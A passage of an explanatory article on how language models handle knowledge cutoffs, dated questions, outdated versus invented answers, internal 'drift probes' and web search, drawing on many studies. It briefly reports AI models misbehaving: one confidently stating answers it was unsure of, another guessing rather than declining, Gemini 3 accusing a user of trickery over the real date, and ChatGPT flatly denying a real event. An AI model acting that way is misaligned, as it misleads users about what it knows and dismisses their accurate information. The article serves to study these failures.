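Two hypothetical models show why the two rankings can differ so much. Out of 100 questions, the first gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10. The second gets 40 right and 20 wrong and declines 40. Both give 20 wrong answers, but that is 67% of the 30 questions the first doesn't get right and 33% of the 60 the second doesn't get right. Fable 5's low ranking therefore means that it tends to guess when it lacks the answer, not that it gives more wrong answers overall than the fourteen models ranked above it.

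A model can also be unsure of an answer without showing it. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

The trade-off also appears between versions of the same model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra wrong answers slightly outnumbered the extra right ones. The newer model would still score higher under right-or-wrong marking, but clearly lower with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

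## Dated questions: finding where a model's knowledge ends

Without a search tool, a model should decline questions about anything that happened after its training text ends. Developers usually publish that date, but a model's answers often begin to fail earlier. *LLMLagBench*, a test built by Piotr Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz, uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find where a model's answers begin to fail. One sample question asks who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. A model whose training text ends in November 2024 cannot know that it was Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

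### How the questions locate a cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items and used DeepSeek-V3 to turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions. They kept only the questions whose answers were hard to predict, about seven for each week. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 then scored each response against the correct answer, from 0 (no overlap) to 2 (full agreement). Its scores largely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

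In date order, a model's scores usually stay fairly high and then drop. An algorithm called PELT finds the drop by dividing the sequence into segments in the way that minimises

misfit within segments + β × number of breaks.

The misfit is commonly the sum of squared differences between each score and the mean of its segment. The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a break for every chance fluctuation. Suppose a model's scores are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. As one segment, they have a mean of 1 and a misfit of 6. A break after the fourth score gives two segments with means of 1.75 and 0.25, and the misfit falls to 1.5. Another break would reduce the misfit by at most 0.25, so with β set to 1 the algorithm reports a single break.

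The test covered 35 models, including these:

| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Breaks in the scores | Cutoff given by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 | September 2021 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | December 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
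| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |

Developers had stated a cutoff for 23 of the models. For at least 13 of these, the last break came more than two months before the stated date. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable than using the developer's date. Seventeen of the 23 gave a date earlier than the developer's, and none gave a later one. GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, so the answer may come from what people wrote online about older chatbots.

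A break shows where correct answers stop, which isn't necessarily where the training text stops. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training text covers them. Grok 4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% across its breaks. GPT-OSS-120B's rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, and its average score after the break was 0.19 out of 2, so most of its answers about later events must have been wrong. The scores don't distinguish fabrications from outdated answers. If a model's training text doesn't cover the boxer George Foreman's death in March 2025, any date it gives for his death is invented, while an answer that he is still alive was once true.

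### Several breaks in one model

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main pretraining text ended in early 2023 and that later training added a smaller amount of newer text. If so, events from the middle period would appear in the training text less often than earlier ones.

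Newer text in a later training stage can change what a model learns about time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in OLMo 2, whose developers pretrained it first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, curated one. The researchers gave the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied present. For the 1-billion-parameter version, that year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The same comparison, using counts of these phrases in samples of the training text, gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

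Separate stages may not explain most of the early breaks, though. Twelve of the 35 models, from nine companies, have their first break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a training stage in the same month. A change in a source they share seems more likely. Every question in the test comes from a news site, and Common Crawl, which many developers use, has removed *New York Times* articles from its recent releases. The questions could also have become harder from that month on, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have no break in that month.

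Post-training can also add newer facts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff may refer only to pretraining, while user preference data collected afterward can contain some information about later events. This could explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's second break came seven months after its stated cutoff.

### Why the last months are thin

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for its models. The "training data cutoff" is the end of the period the training text covers, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. In a 2026 version of the page, the dates are January 2026 and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, and both are January 2026 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic still distinguished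 the two cutoffs in October 2026.

One reason for such a gap is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 400 web pages published in December 2024 mention the New York shooting, as do 50 more from each of the next 12 months.

| Training text ends | Pages so far | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | – |
| December 2024 | 400 | First reports, many of them reusing the same agency text |
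| June 2025 | 700 | Follow-up reports and encyclopedia entries |
| December 2025 | 1,000 | Reviews of the year and anniversary articles |

A model whose training text ends in December 2024 has at most 400 pages to learn from about the event, whereas it would have 1,000 about an equally prominent event a year earlier. The real difference is probably larger, because developers remove near-identical reports and web crawlers miss some pages until later. The training text may therefore contain as little about a famous event from the last weeks before the cutoff as about an obscure one from years before, and the model may be as likely to invent an answer.

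### Old pages in new crawls

A recent crawl also contains plenty of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly copies of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured various models' perplexity on each copy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the model predicted the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

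For the Pythia models, that month was March 2020, which matches the copy of Wikipedia in their training text. For RedPajama, it was mid-2019, although its developers had included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these old versions came from web crawls, which pick up old copies of pages on other sites. Software for removing duplicates often misses these copies because they differ slightly, for example in their citation numbers.

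A comparison of two Pythia models supports this explanation. For the standard model, developers deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. In a model trained on deduplicated text, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies of each version the training data contains, as well as the date of the newest one.

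van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the measurement on five newer models with training text up to December 2023. The effective cutoffs were 37 to 63 months earlier. This doesn't mean that the models know nothing about those months, as a comparison of methods for Llama 3.1 8B shows:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Developer's statement | December 2023 |
| Verb tense, by month | April 2023 |
| Dated news questions (chat version) | March 2023 |
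| Best-matching version of Wikipedia | May 2019 |

The Wikipedia method shows which version of a much-edited page the model reproduces best, so it is a better guide to facts that editors revise than to news. Cheng and colleagues found no such lag when they tested older models on *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication. They give the example of someone who asks a model with a stated 2023 cutoff for tax advice, when most of the tax pages in its training data date from 2022.

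The lag also affects answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues had base versions of OLMo 2 complete sentences about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. Only 4% of the answers were correct as of 2023, when the training text ended. Another 81% had been correct in earlier years, and 15% were invented.

### Why a model doesn't know today's date

A model's parameters are the same on the day of its release and two years later. Unless the prompt includes the date, nothing the model receives changes from one day to the next. The model can't get the current date from its training text either, because an article from 2015 and one from 2023 were each written with their own date as the present.

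Base models therefore give no consistent answer for the current year. When van Adrichem and colleagues had the smaller OLMo 2 model complete ten sentences about what year it is, it gave years averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of post-training, it always answered 2023. They then repeated that stage with every year in the examples moved forward by 200, and the model answered 2223. When they removed all the years instead, it settled on 2021. So the examples taught the model both to answer consistently and which year to give.

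Even if a model can state its cutoff exactly, it should guess a later date for today, because people use it after that cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 has a stated cutoff of January 2025, and Anthropic released it that May. If people used it evenly over the following year, the average conversation would take place in November 2025, ten months after the stated cutoff.

Some models instead insist on the earlier date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without internet access in November 2025, one day before its release. The model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused him of trickery when he told it the year. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*,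 a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar behaviour during ordinary editing. The post's writer had given the model a nonfiction newsletter about recent events, and a summary of the model's reasoning called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

Models can also treat dates covered by their training text as being in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Google's Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. Its response described that month as being in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025.

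These are single conversations, so they can't show how common the problem is, but the consequences can be serious when the question is about breaking news. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* attributed this to the model's cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes it to the product not running a web search, since ChatGPT searched and answered the same question correctly two days later. Both explanations are partly right, because the model had no information about the event and didn't search for any. But they don't explain the flat denial, since having no record of an event after the cutoff isn't evidence that it didn't happen.

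### What stating the date changes

Developers can put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by giving models each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. After extra training on such prompts, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked. But its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases, and the year they implied was always between 2019 and 2030. Without the extra training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The largest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, always gave the stated year, but its tenses matched that year only 53.3% of the time.

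Most of these years are far from any date a real user would need, so the low figures overstate the practical problem. They do show that a model can repeat a date correctly without applying it to the rest of its text. Editing the parameters had a similarly limited effect. When edits moved the year implied by verb tense to within six years of the target, the model still stated the year as 2022 or 2023. Edits to the stated year hardly changed the tenses.

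A date in the prompt can still help when the model has learned both an old fact and its replacement. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests this with Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which merged many local units into others. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of the 16 models tested gave only the old unit in 89–100% of their answers. The other four, three of them recent Claude models, did so in 6–70% of answers. For these four, the range fell to 0–38% when the system prompt gave a date after the reform. A date can't supply a fact the model never learned, so it would not have helped ChatGPT with Maduro's capture, except perhaps by making it more obvious that a search was needed.

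### Holding a model to an earlier date

Researchers who test whether models can forecast events often want a model to answer as if it were an earlier year. This would be easy if the model stored facts by date and could ignore the later ones. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can do this, using 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told the model to assume a knowledge cutoff before the event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred, so the right answer was "no".

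The model answered correctly 69.7% of the time when the assumed cutoff was one year before the event, and 74.9% when it was nine years before. When the model first had to write one sentence restating its cutoff and another recalling relevant facts with their years, its average success rate over ten cutoffs rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. The true improvement may be smaller, because the test had no events from before the assumed cutoff, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%.

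Indirect questions are often harder. A question about airline passenger numbers in 2020, asked with a cutoff in 2019, doesn't mention the pandemic, but a model that predicts a collapse has probably used information about the pandemic. On indirect multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o chose the answer that fitted the cutoff 50.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% on questions that asked about later events directly. Telling it to think step by step cut its success on the indirect questions to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings up relevant facts from after the cutoff. With the two recall sentences instead, GPT-4o reached 66.4%.

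The researchers kept only historical events that Llama could date, so missing dates can't explain its failures on them. It seems that a model learns an event's date as one more fact about the event, and can use the event in an answer without taking the date into account.

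## Offices that changed hands: outdated answers and invented ones

When a football club has changed coaches since a model's cutoff, the model can name a former coach or someone who never coached the club. Tests that locate cutoffs count both answers as wrong. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors by comparing each answer with the full record of who has held the position.

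The histories came from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, as it stood in April 2026. The researchers wrote 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. Each question gives a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" They put the questions to six post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

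### Five kinds of answer

Suppose a club had coach A until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from then on. The question asks who coaches the club in 2026. How Elbadry and colleagues classify an answer depends on the model's cutoff:

| Answer | Cutoff in 2022 | Cutoff in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outdated, and already wrong at the cutoff ("stale recall") | Wrong, with no change since the cutoff ("anachronism") |
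| B | Outdated, but right at the cutoff ("obsolete-current") | Anachronism |
| C | Right despite the change (not one of the five classes) | Right ("stable-correct") |
| D, who never coached the club | Matches no recorded holder ("confabulation") | Matches no recorded holder (not one of the five classes) |

The cutoff fully explains only answer B from the model with the 2022 cutoff, because a model that had learned everything in its training text would give that answer. If the same model answers A, it failed to learn or use information about a change that happened before its training text ended.

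### How many answers were outdated

The paper's counts, which exclude refusals and garbled output, give the following shares of wrong answers about positions that had changed hands since the cutoff.

| Model and cutoff | Wrong answers | Right at the cutoff | Already outdated at the cutoff | No recorded holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, September 2022 | 1,219 | 13.5% | 15.6% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 499 | 9.2% | 11.6% | 79.2% |
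| Llama 3.1 8B, December 2023 | 489 | 16.6% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, June 2024 | 263 | 7.2% | 6.8% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, June 2024 | 262 | 21.4% | 27.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, June 2024 | 257 | 11.3% | 16.0% | 72.8% |

Outdated answers made up 14–48% of these errors, and names that matched no recorded holder made up 52–86%. Across the six models, only 13% of the wrong answers named the person or company that held the position at the cutoff.

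The cutoff doesn't explain all the unmatched names, because the models did badly on unchanged positions too. They answered only 8–24% of those questions correctly, again excluding refusals and garbled output. Most of their other answers fall into a class that mixes unmatched names with people who held the position at the cutoff but not in the year asked about, so the rate of invention can't be compared exactly. But a model that never learned who coached a club before its cutoff would probably have to invent a name for any year. For many of these positions, the more likely cause is that the model knew too little about them.

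A model can give an outdated answer only if it has learned a former holder, so a model that has learned more should make more outdated errors and fewer invented ones. The two Gemma models, which come from the same family and have the same assigned cutoff, support this. The larger one gave 127 outdated answers and 135 unmatched ones, and the smaller one gave 70 and 187. Well-known positions should also draw more outdated answers and fewer invented ones, because a model is more likely to have learned their former holders.

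A cutoff can cause fabrication more directly when the subject is new. *EvoWiki* (2024), a benchmark built from successive versions of Wikidata, separates facts that changed from "uncharted" facts that first appeared after the cutoff. An uncharted fact has no older answer to repeat, so a model that doesn't decline to answer has to guess. Elbadry and colleagues mostly tested positions that did have older answers, since 92% of their positions had changed hands at least once before the cutoff.

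### Unmatched names and faulty records

An unmatched name isn't necessarily an invention. Elbadry and colleagues point out that the recorded history may be incomplete or their software may have failed to recognise another spelling. The software also treated ambiguous matches as no match. But because it accepted a surname alone, it could also mistake an invented person for a former holder with the same surname.

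Wikidata has serious gaps in some areas. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited its Wikidata-based questions about company headquarters and found that about 75% had out-of-date answers. For example, Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. Records of prime ministers and coaches are probably better, and Elbadry and colleagues chose positions for which Wikidata records start and end dates. Checking a sample of the unmatched names by hand would show how many are inventions.

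Some wrong answers may be mix-ups between similar names. When asked who coaches NK Lokomotiva, a club in Zagreb, Llama 2 answered "Bilić", presumably meaning Slaven Bilić, a Croatian who once coached Lokomotiv Moscow. He has never coached the Zagreb club, but the model may have combined real facts to produce the answer, as GPT-4.1 did with its marketing reference.

The cutoffs are approximate too. The researchers use the months in which the models came out, September 2023 for Mistral 7B and June 2024 for Gemma 2 9B, so the real cutoffs are probably earlier. Some answers counted as already outdated at the cutoff may therefore have been the latest the model could have learned.

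### Reading a change from the model's activity

Elbadry and colleagues also looked for a sign, inside the model, that a position had changed hands since the cutoff. They recorded the model's activity at the first meaningful token of each answer as a list of numbers, h, and trained a "drift probe" to calculate

score = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score predicts a change.

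They put all questions about one position into either the training set or the test set, so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising which positions had changed. They also used only years after each model's cutoff, because a question about 2025 is much more likely to involve a change than one about 2012, and the probe could use the year to guess the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.94–0.98 with all years included and 0.80–0.93 with only the later years. Eleven existing methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or falsehood averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 across the six models, which is close to chance.

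Since the training text can't describe a change that happened after it ended, the probe may instead detect how likely a change was. *MuLan* (2024) found evidence that models represent whether a fact is of a kind that changes. To see whether this was enough, Elbadry and colleagues calculated a simple forecast from each position's history:

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−ρ × years since the cutoff),

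where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. A club that changed coach every two years has a ρ of 0.5, so four years after the cutoff the forecast is 0.86. For a club that changed coach every ten years, it is 0.33. On positions with at least one earlier change, this forecast had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe.

The probe therefore detects more than the average rate of change, but a constant rate is a crude forecast. Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania at Llama 2's cutoff in September 2022, and the state's term limit required him to leave office in January 2023, so the training text could have made that change predictable. The probe also did best on positions whose holders often appear near dates in an open training corpus (0.95 for the top quarter, 0.78 for the bottom quarter), which fits this explanation.

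In another test, the researchers asked two models the same questions, all about positions that had changed hands between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5–99.8% of cases. The wording of the questions can't explain this difference. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the probes' training may explain some of it.

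The probe's score depends on more than whether the answer names a former holder. In Llama 2, when the model named someone who had left the position before the cutoff, the average score was +4.1 if the position had changed hands again after the cutoff and −5.7 if it hadn't.

### Why confidence doesn't reveal a change

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. The researchers trained two similar probes, one to predict whether the model was uncertain and one to predict whether its answer was correct, then measured the angles between the directions of these probes and the drift probe. The three directions were nearly perpendicular to each other: the cosines of the angles were all between −0.09 and 0.09, where 0 is exactly perpendicular.

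If two directions are perpendicular, moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. A model can therefore be confident in an answer that the drift probe gives a high score, and this happened often. A filter set at the 80th percentile of uncertainty missed 55% of the answers that named someone who had left office before the cutoff, and the models were more confident in 31% of those answers than in a typical correct one.

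The angles alone are weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Even the probes for correctness and uncertainty had cosines of at most 0.15, although the models were usually less certain when they were wrong. The correlations between the drift and uncertainty scores, which were at most 0.20, are more informative. When the researchers removed ten directions related to uncertainty from the activity and retrained the drift probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.005.

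The confidence-based methods also did poorly for a simpler reason. The models were wrong about most positions, whether or not the office had changed hands, so even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have flagged both groups. Elbadry and colleagues accept that the comparison tests whether the signals differ and doesn't rank the methods.

### Telling an outdated answer from an unmatched one

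For positions that had changed hands, a second probe distinguished unmatched answers from those naming someone who had left before the cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.89–0.99. The estimate for Qwen is the least certain because only 18 of its answers in the whole dataset named someone who had left by then.

This result suggests that a model is in a different state when it repeats an old answer than when it makes one up, but it doesn't show that the model represents where its answer came from. A model that names a former coach has learned something about the club, while one that invents a name may have learned nothing about it. The probe could therefore be detecting familiarity with the club, as the signals for known and unknown names reflect familiarity with a name. Elbadry and colleagues could test this by running the probe on invented answers about clubs whose coaches the same model names correctly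 for other years.

Outdated and unmatched answers emerged in much the same way, despite the different internal states. The researchers measured how much each feed-forward layer contributed to the chosen name and found nearly the same pattern across layers for both, with correlations of 0.82 to nearly 1. This fits the view that both come from ordinary next-token prediction.

### Using the signal to decide what to check

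A probe can find information that the model never uses. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether answers are affected by a direction based on the average difference between outdated and correct answers about heads of government. They didn't test the drift probe's direction in this way. Removing the direction they did test changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and 4–9% of the answers from three other models. Adding it made the former holder's name less likely in all five models tested, but made the current holder's name hardly any more likely in Llama 2. The models may therefore contain information that an answer is out of date without using it, much as the Bielik models recognised that athletes were unfamiliar but described them anyway.

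Other software could act on it instead. The researchers simulated a system that can check one answer in five against Wikidata and has to choose which ones:

| Basis for choosing | Changed positions found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
| Forecast from the position's history | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The forecast needs only a list of past holders, and looking inside the model improves on it by 14 percentage points. This gain is useful, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

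The paper also reports overall accuracy of 76.5% with the drift probe and 71.7% with random checks. Random checks could reach 71.7% only if the models were right about 65% of the time unaided, but the paper's own counts allow for at most 23%. The accuracy figures probably cover a different set of questions from the counts or were scored differently.

Even a perfect drift probe would miss many errors. In five of the six models, wrong answers that named a past holder were more common for unchanged positions than for changed ones, partly because there were more questions about unchanged positions. The drift probe gave these answers negative scores on average, so a system that relied on it would rarely check them. It also would not check for invented names for unchanged positions.

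All six models are also small and old, and the researchers plan to test larger ones. Larger models should be able to name more of the former holders. If the pattern in the Gemma models continues, a greater share of their errors will be outdated answers.

### When the newer answer is in the training text

Some outdated answers are not caused by the training cutoff. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 in positions such as chief executive, head coach and head of state. They put each question to four base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with and without a date, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the former and new holders. They kept only the handovers where the model gave the new holder a reasonable probability when the question included a date.

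In 4.1–10.3% of these cases, the model preferred the former holder when the question had no date, even though adding the date made it prefer the new one. Stating the date in one line at the start of the prompt corrected 61–81% of these errors. The error rate was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%. A plausible cause is that older names have had more time to accumulate mentions, but the researchers tested this only indirectly. They also compared only two names, so their results don't show how often a model would invent a third.

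Hossain and colleagues trained their own probe to detect these conflicts, but its AUROC was only 0.47–0.66. The signal Elbadry and colleagues found therefore seems to be specific to changes after the cutoff and is unlikely to be a general sign that an answer is out of date.

The form of the question also affects whether a model gives an outdated answer. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, tested models on facts that had changed in dated reports from two cloud computing services and the World Health Organization. According to a summary in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), the models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words.

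### A reform with thousands of consequences

*ViAdminShift* has a cleaner control than most such tests because Vietnam's 2025 reform changed most local units on a single day and left some unchanged. Seven small models that lacked information about the reform gave outdated answers to 49–53% of all questions. Where both the province and the ward (the smallest local unit) had changed, 88–95% of their answers were outdated and at most 1% were right. Where neither had changed, 73–91% were right.

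These models made far more outdated errors than the models Elbadry and colleagues tested, whose errors were mostly unmatched names. This is probably because the Vietnamese questions usually contained the old address, and the multiple-choice versions listed the old answer as an option, so the models could give an outdated answer without having memorized anything. The balance between outdated and invented answers therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

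Learning about a change can also lead a model to make new errors. At least 20 of 67 models had learned about the reform, but they had learned the new provinces much better than the new wards. Among these models, Muse-Glimmer-30B gave the wrong successor for 80% of the wards that had not changed, and four others did so for 4–44%. A model trained on the headlines about an event but not the details may therefore invent changes. This seems most likely for events shortly before the cutoff.

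### Right answers with wrong dates

An answer can be up to date and still contain an invented detail. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about current facts and had them state the dates that supported their answers. One model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong date for the start of his reign.

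| Model, Wikipedia questions | Right answer | Right answer and right date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| Average of all eight | 56.9% | 35.2% |

On average, the two columns differ by 21.7 percentage points, so nearly two in five right answers lacked a correct date. The gap was larger for questions about same-sex marriage laws, where the averages were 83.5% and 40.7%. The exact figures are uncertain because another model judged the dates, and it was right in 91.1% of the cases the researchers checked. Its mistakes are too few to explain gaps of this size.

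The Swedish king came to the throne in 1973, so a training cutoff can't explain an error about him. A more likely cause is that people mention his name far more often than the date, which is also why models learn a paper's first author but not its page numbers.

Kim and colleagues also included questions with no correct answer, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. One model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001 itself. Although the prompt included relevant rows from the database, GPT-4o handled only 62.4% of such questions correctly, and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%.

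### Answer keys that go out of date

A test can also mark an up-to-date answer as false. The 2023 benchmark SelfAware gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the answer keys of five popular benchmarks with facts retrieved from the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change, 24–64% of the listed answers no longer matched.

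The researchers then counted how often a model's answer matched the current facts but not the key. Across eight models, this happened on 8–24% of these questions, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks. Scoring against an old key counts these answers as errors, just like fabrications, and gives outdated answers full marks, so it can make a model with newer knowledge look less accurate than it is.

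These rates are probably too high. The retrieval system was right in only about 90% of the cases people checked. The 64% comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where random answers would disagree with the answer key only half the time. So some of the mismatches must come from the comparison rather than from changes in the world.

Stating the year in the question, as Elbadry and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. If a question asks who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the answer key's "Josh Shapiro" will still be correct after he leaves office.

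## Models with a search tool: whether current information stops the inventions

A search tool can help show whether a model's errors come from missing or outdated knowledge. If a model names the wrong coach for that reason, it should give the right name once a page containing it is in the prompt. Errors that persist even with the right page there need another explanation.

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-4. They asked it 500 questions, a quarter of which had answers that change within a year. For each question, they ran a Google search and put ten results into the prompt in date order. They counted an answer as correct only if every claim in it was true. Accuracy rose from 28.6% without search to 75.6% with it. Some of that gain came from questions GPT-4 had declined to answer without search, including 60% of the fast-changing ones.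 Accuracy also rose, from 58.2% to 88.7%, on questions about the world before 2022, most of which GPT-4's training text could have covered.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) separates old facts from new ones more clearly. The revised version includes tests from August 2026 on 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs and 288 questions whose answers had changed since those cutoffs. The models could search up to twice per question but were not required to.

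| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search available | Changed facts, search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |

The training cutoff can't have caused the errors on older facts, yet search removed around half of them or more. The models had either never learned these facts or couldn't recall them. Of the 681 older questions for which Haiku searched, 295 answers went from wrong to right, but 33 went from right to wrong.

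The benefit is less uniform on prompts from real users. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 prompts from real conversations and, for those where each model had chosen to search, compared its answers with search on and off. With search on, factual accuracy scores, out of 5, rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3 and by similar amounts for Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but fell from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. I would treat so small a fall as weak evidence that search reduced accuracy, because the scores came from other language models, which were within a point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time.

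### References written with search switched on

BibTeX is a text format that stores a reference as labelled fields, such as author, year and pages, for software to format. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of a paper and asked for its BibTeX entry. Each model had its developer's search tool.

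The 931 papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were among the most cited papers of 2010–2022, some were little-cited papers from 2015–2025, and the rest were from 2025 and 2026, almost all published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers checked nine citation fields against bibliographic databases and accepted details from either the preprint or the published version.

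The models searched for 97.4% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right throughout.

| Field | Much-cited papers | Little-cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
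| Issue number | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Type of publication | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The author row overstates how well the models did, because the prompt had already given them the name. When every surname had to match, overall accuracy on authors dropped from 90.7% to 79.6%, partly because models shortened the author list. Most of the title errors were small formatting differences.

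The models left out 10.1% of the fields, far more than the 1.8% that the researchers classed as fabricated. Another 3.5% were partly right, and 1.0% were taken from another paper or the wrong version. About a quarter of the "fabricated" fields were wrong publication types, such as a conference paper filed under "misc". At most one entry in seven contained a field classed as fabricated. By comparison, the 26 closed-book models in the biomedical test invented more than half of their references, but the tasks differ because the models with search started from a real title.

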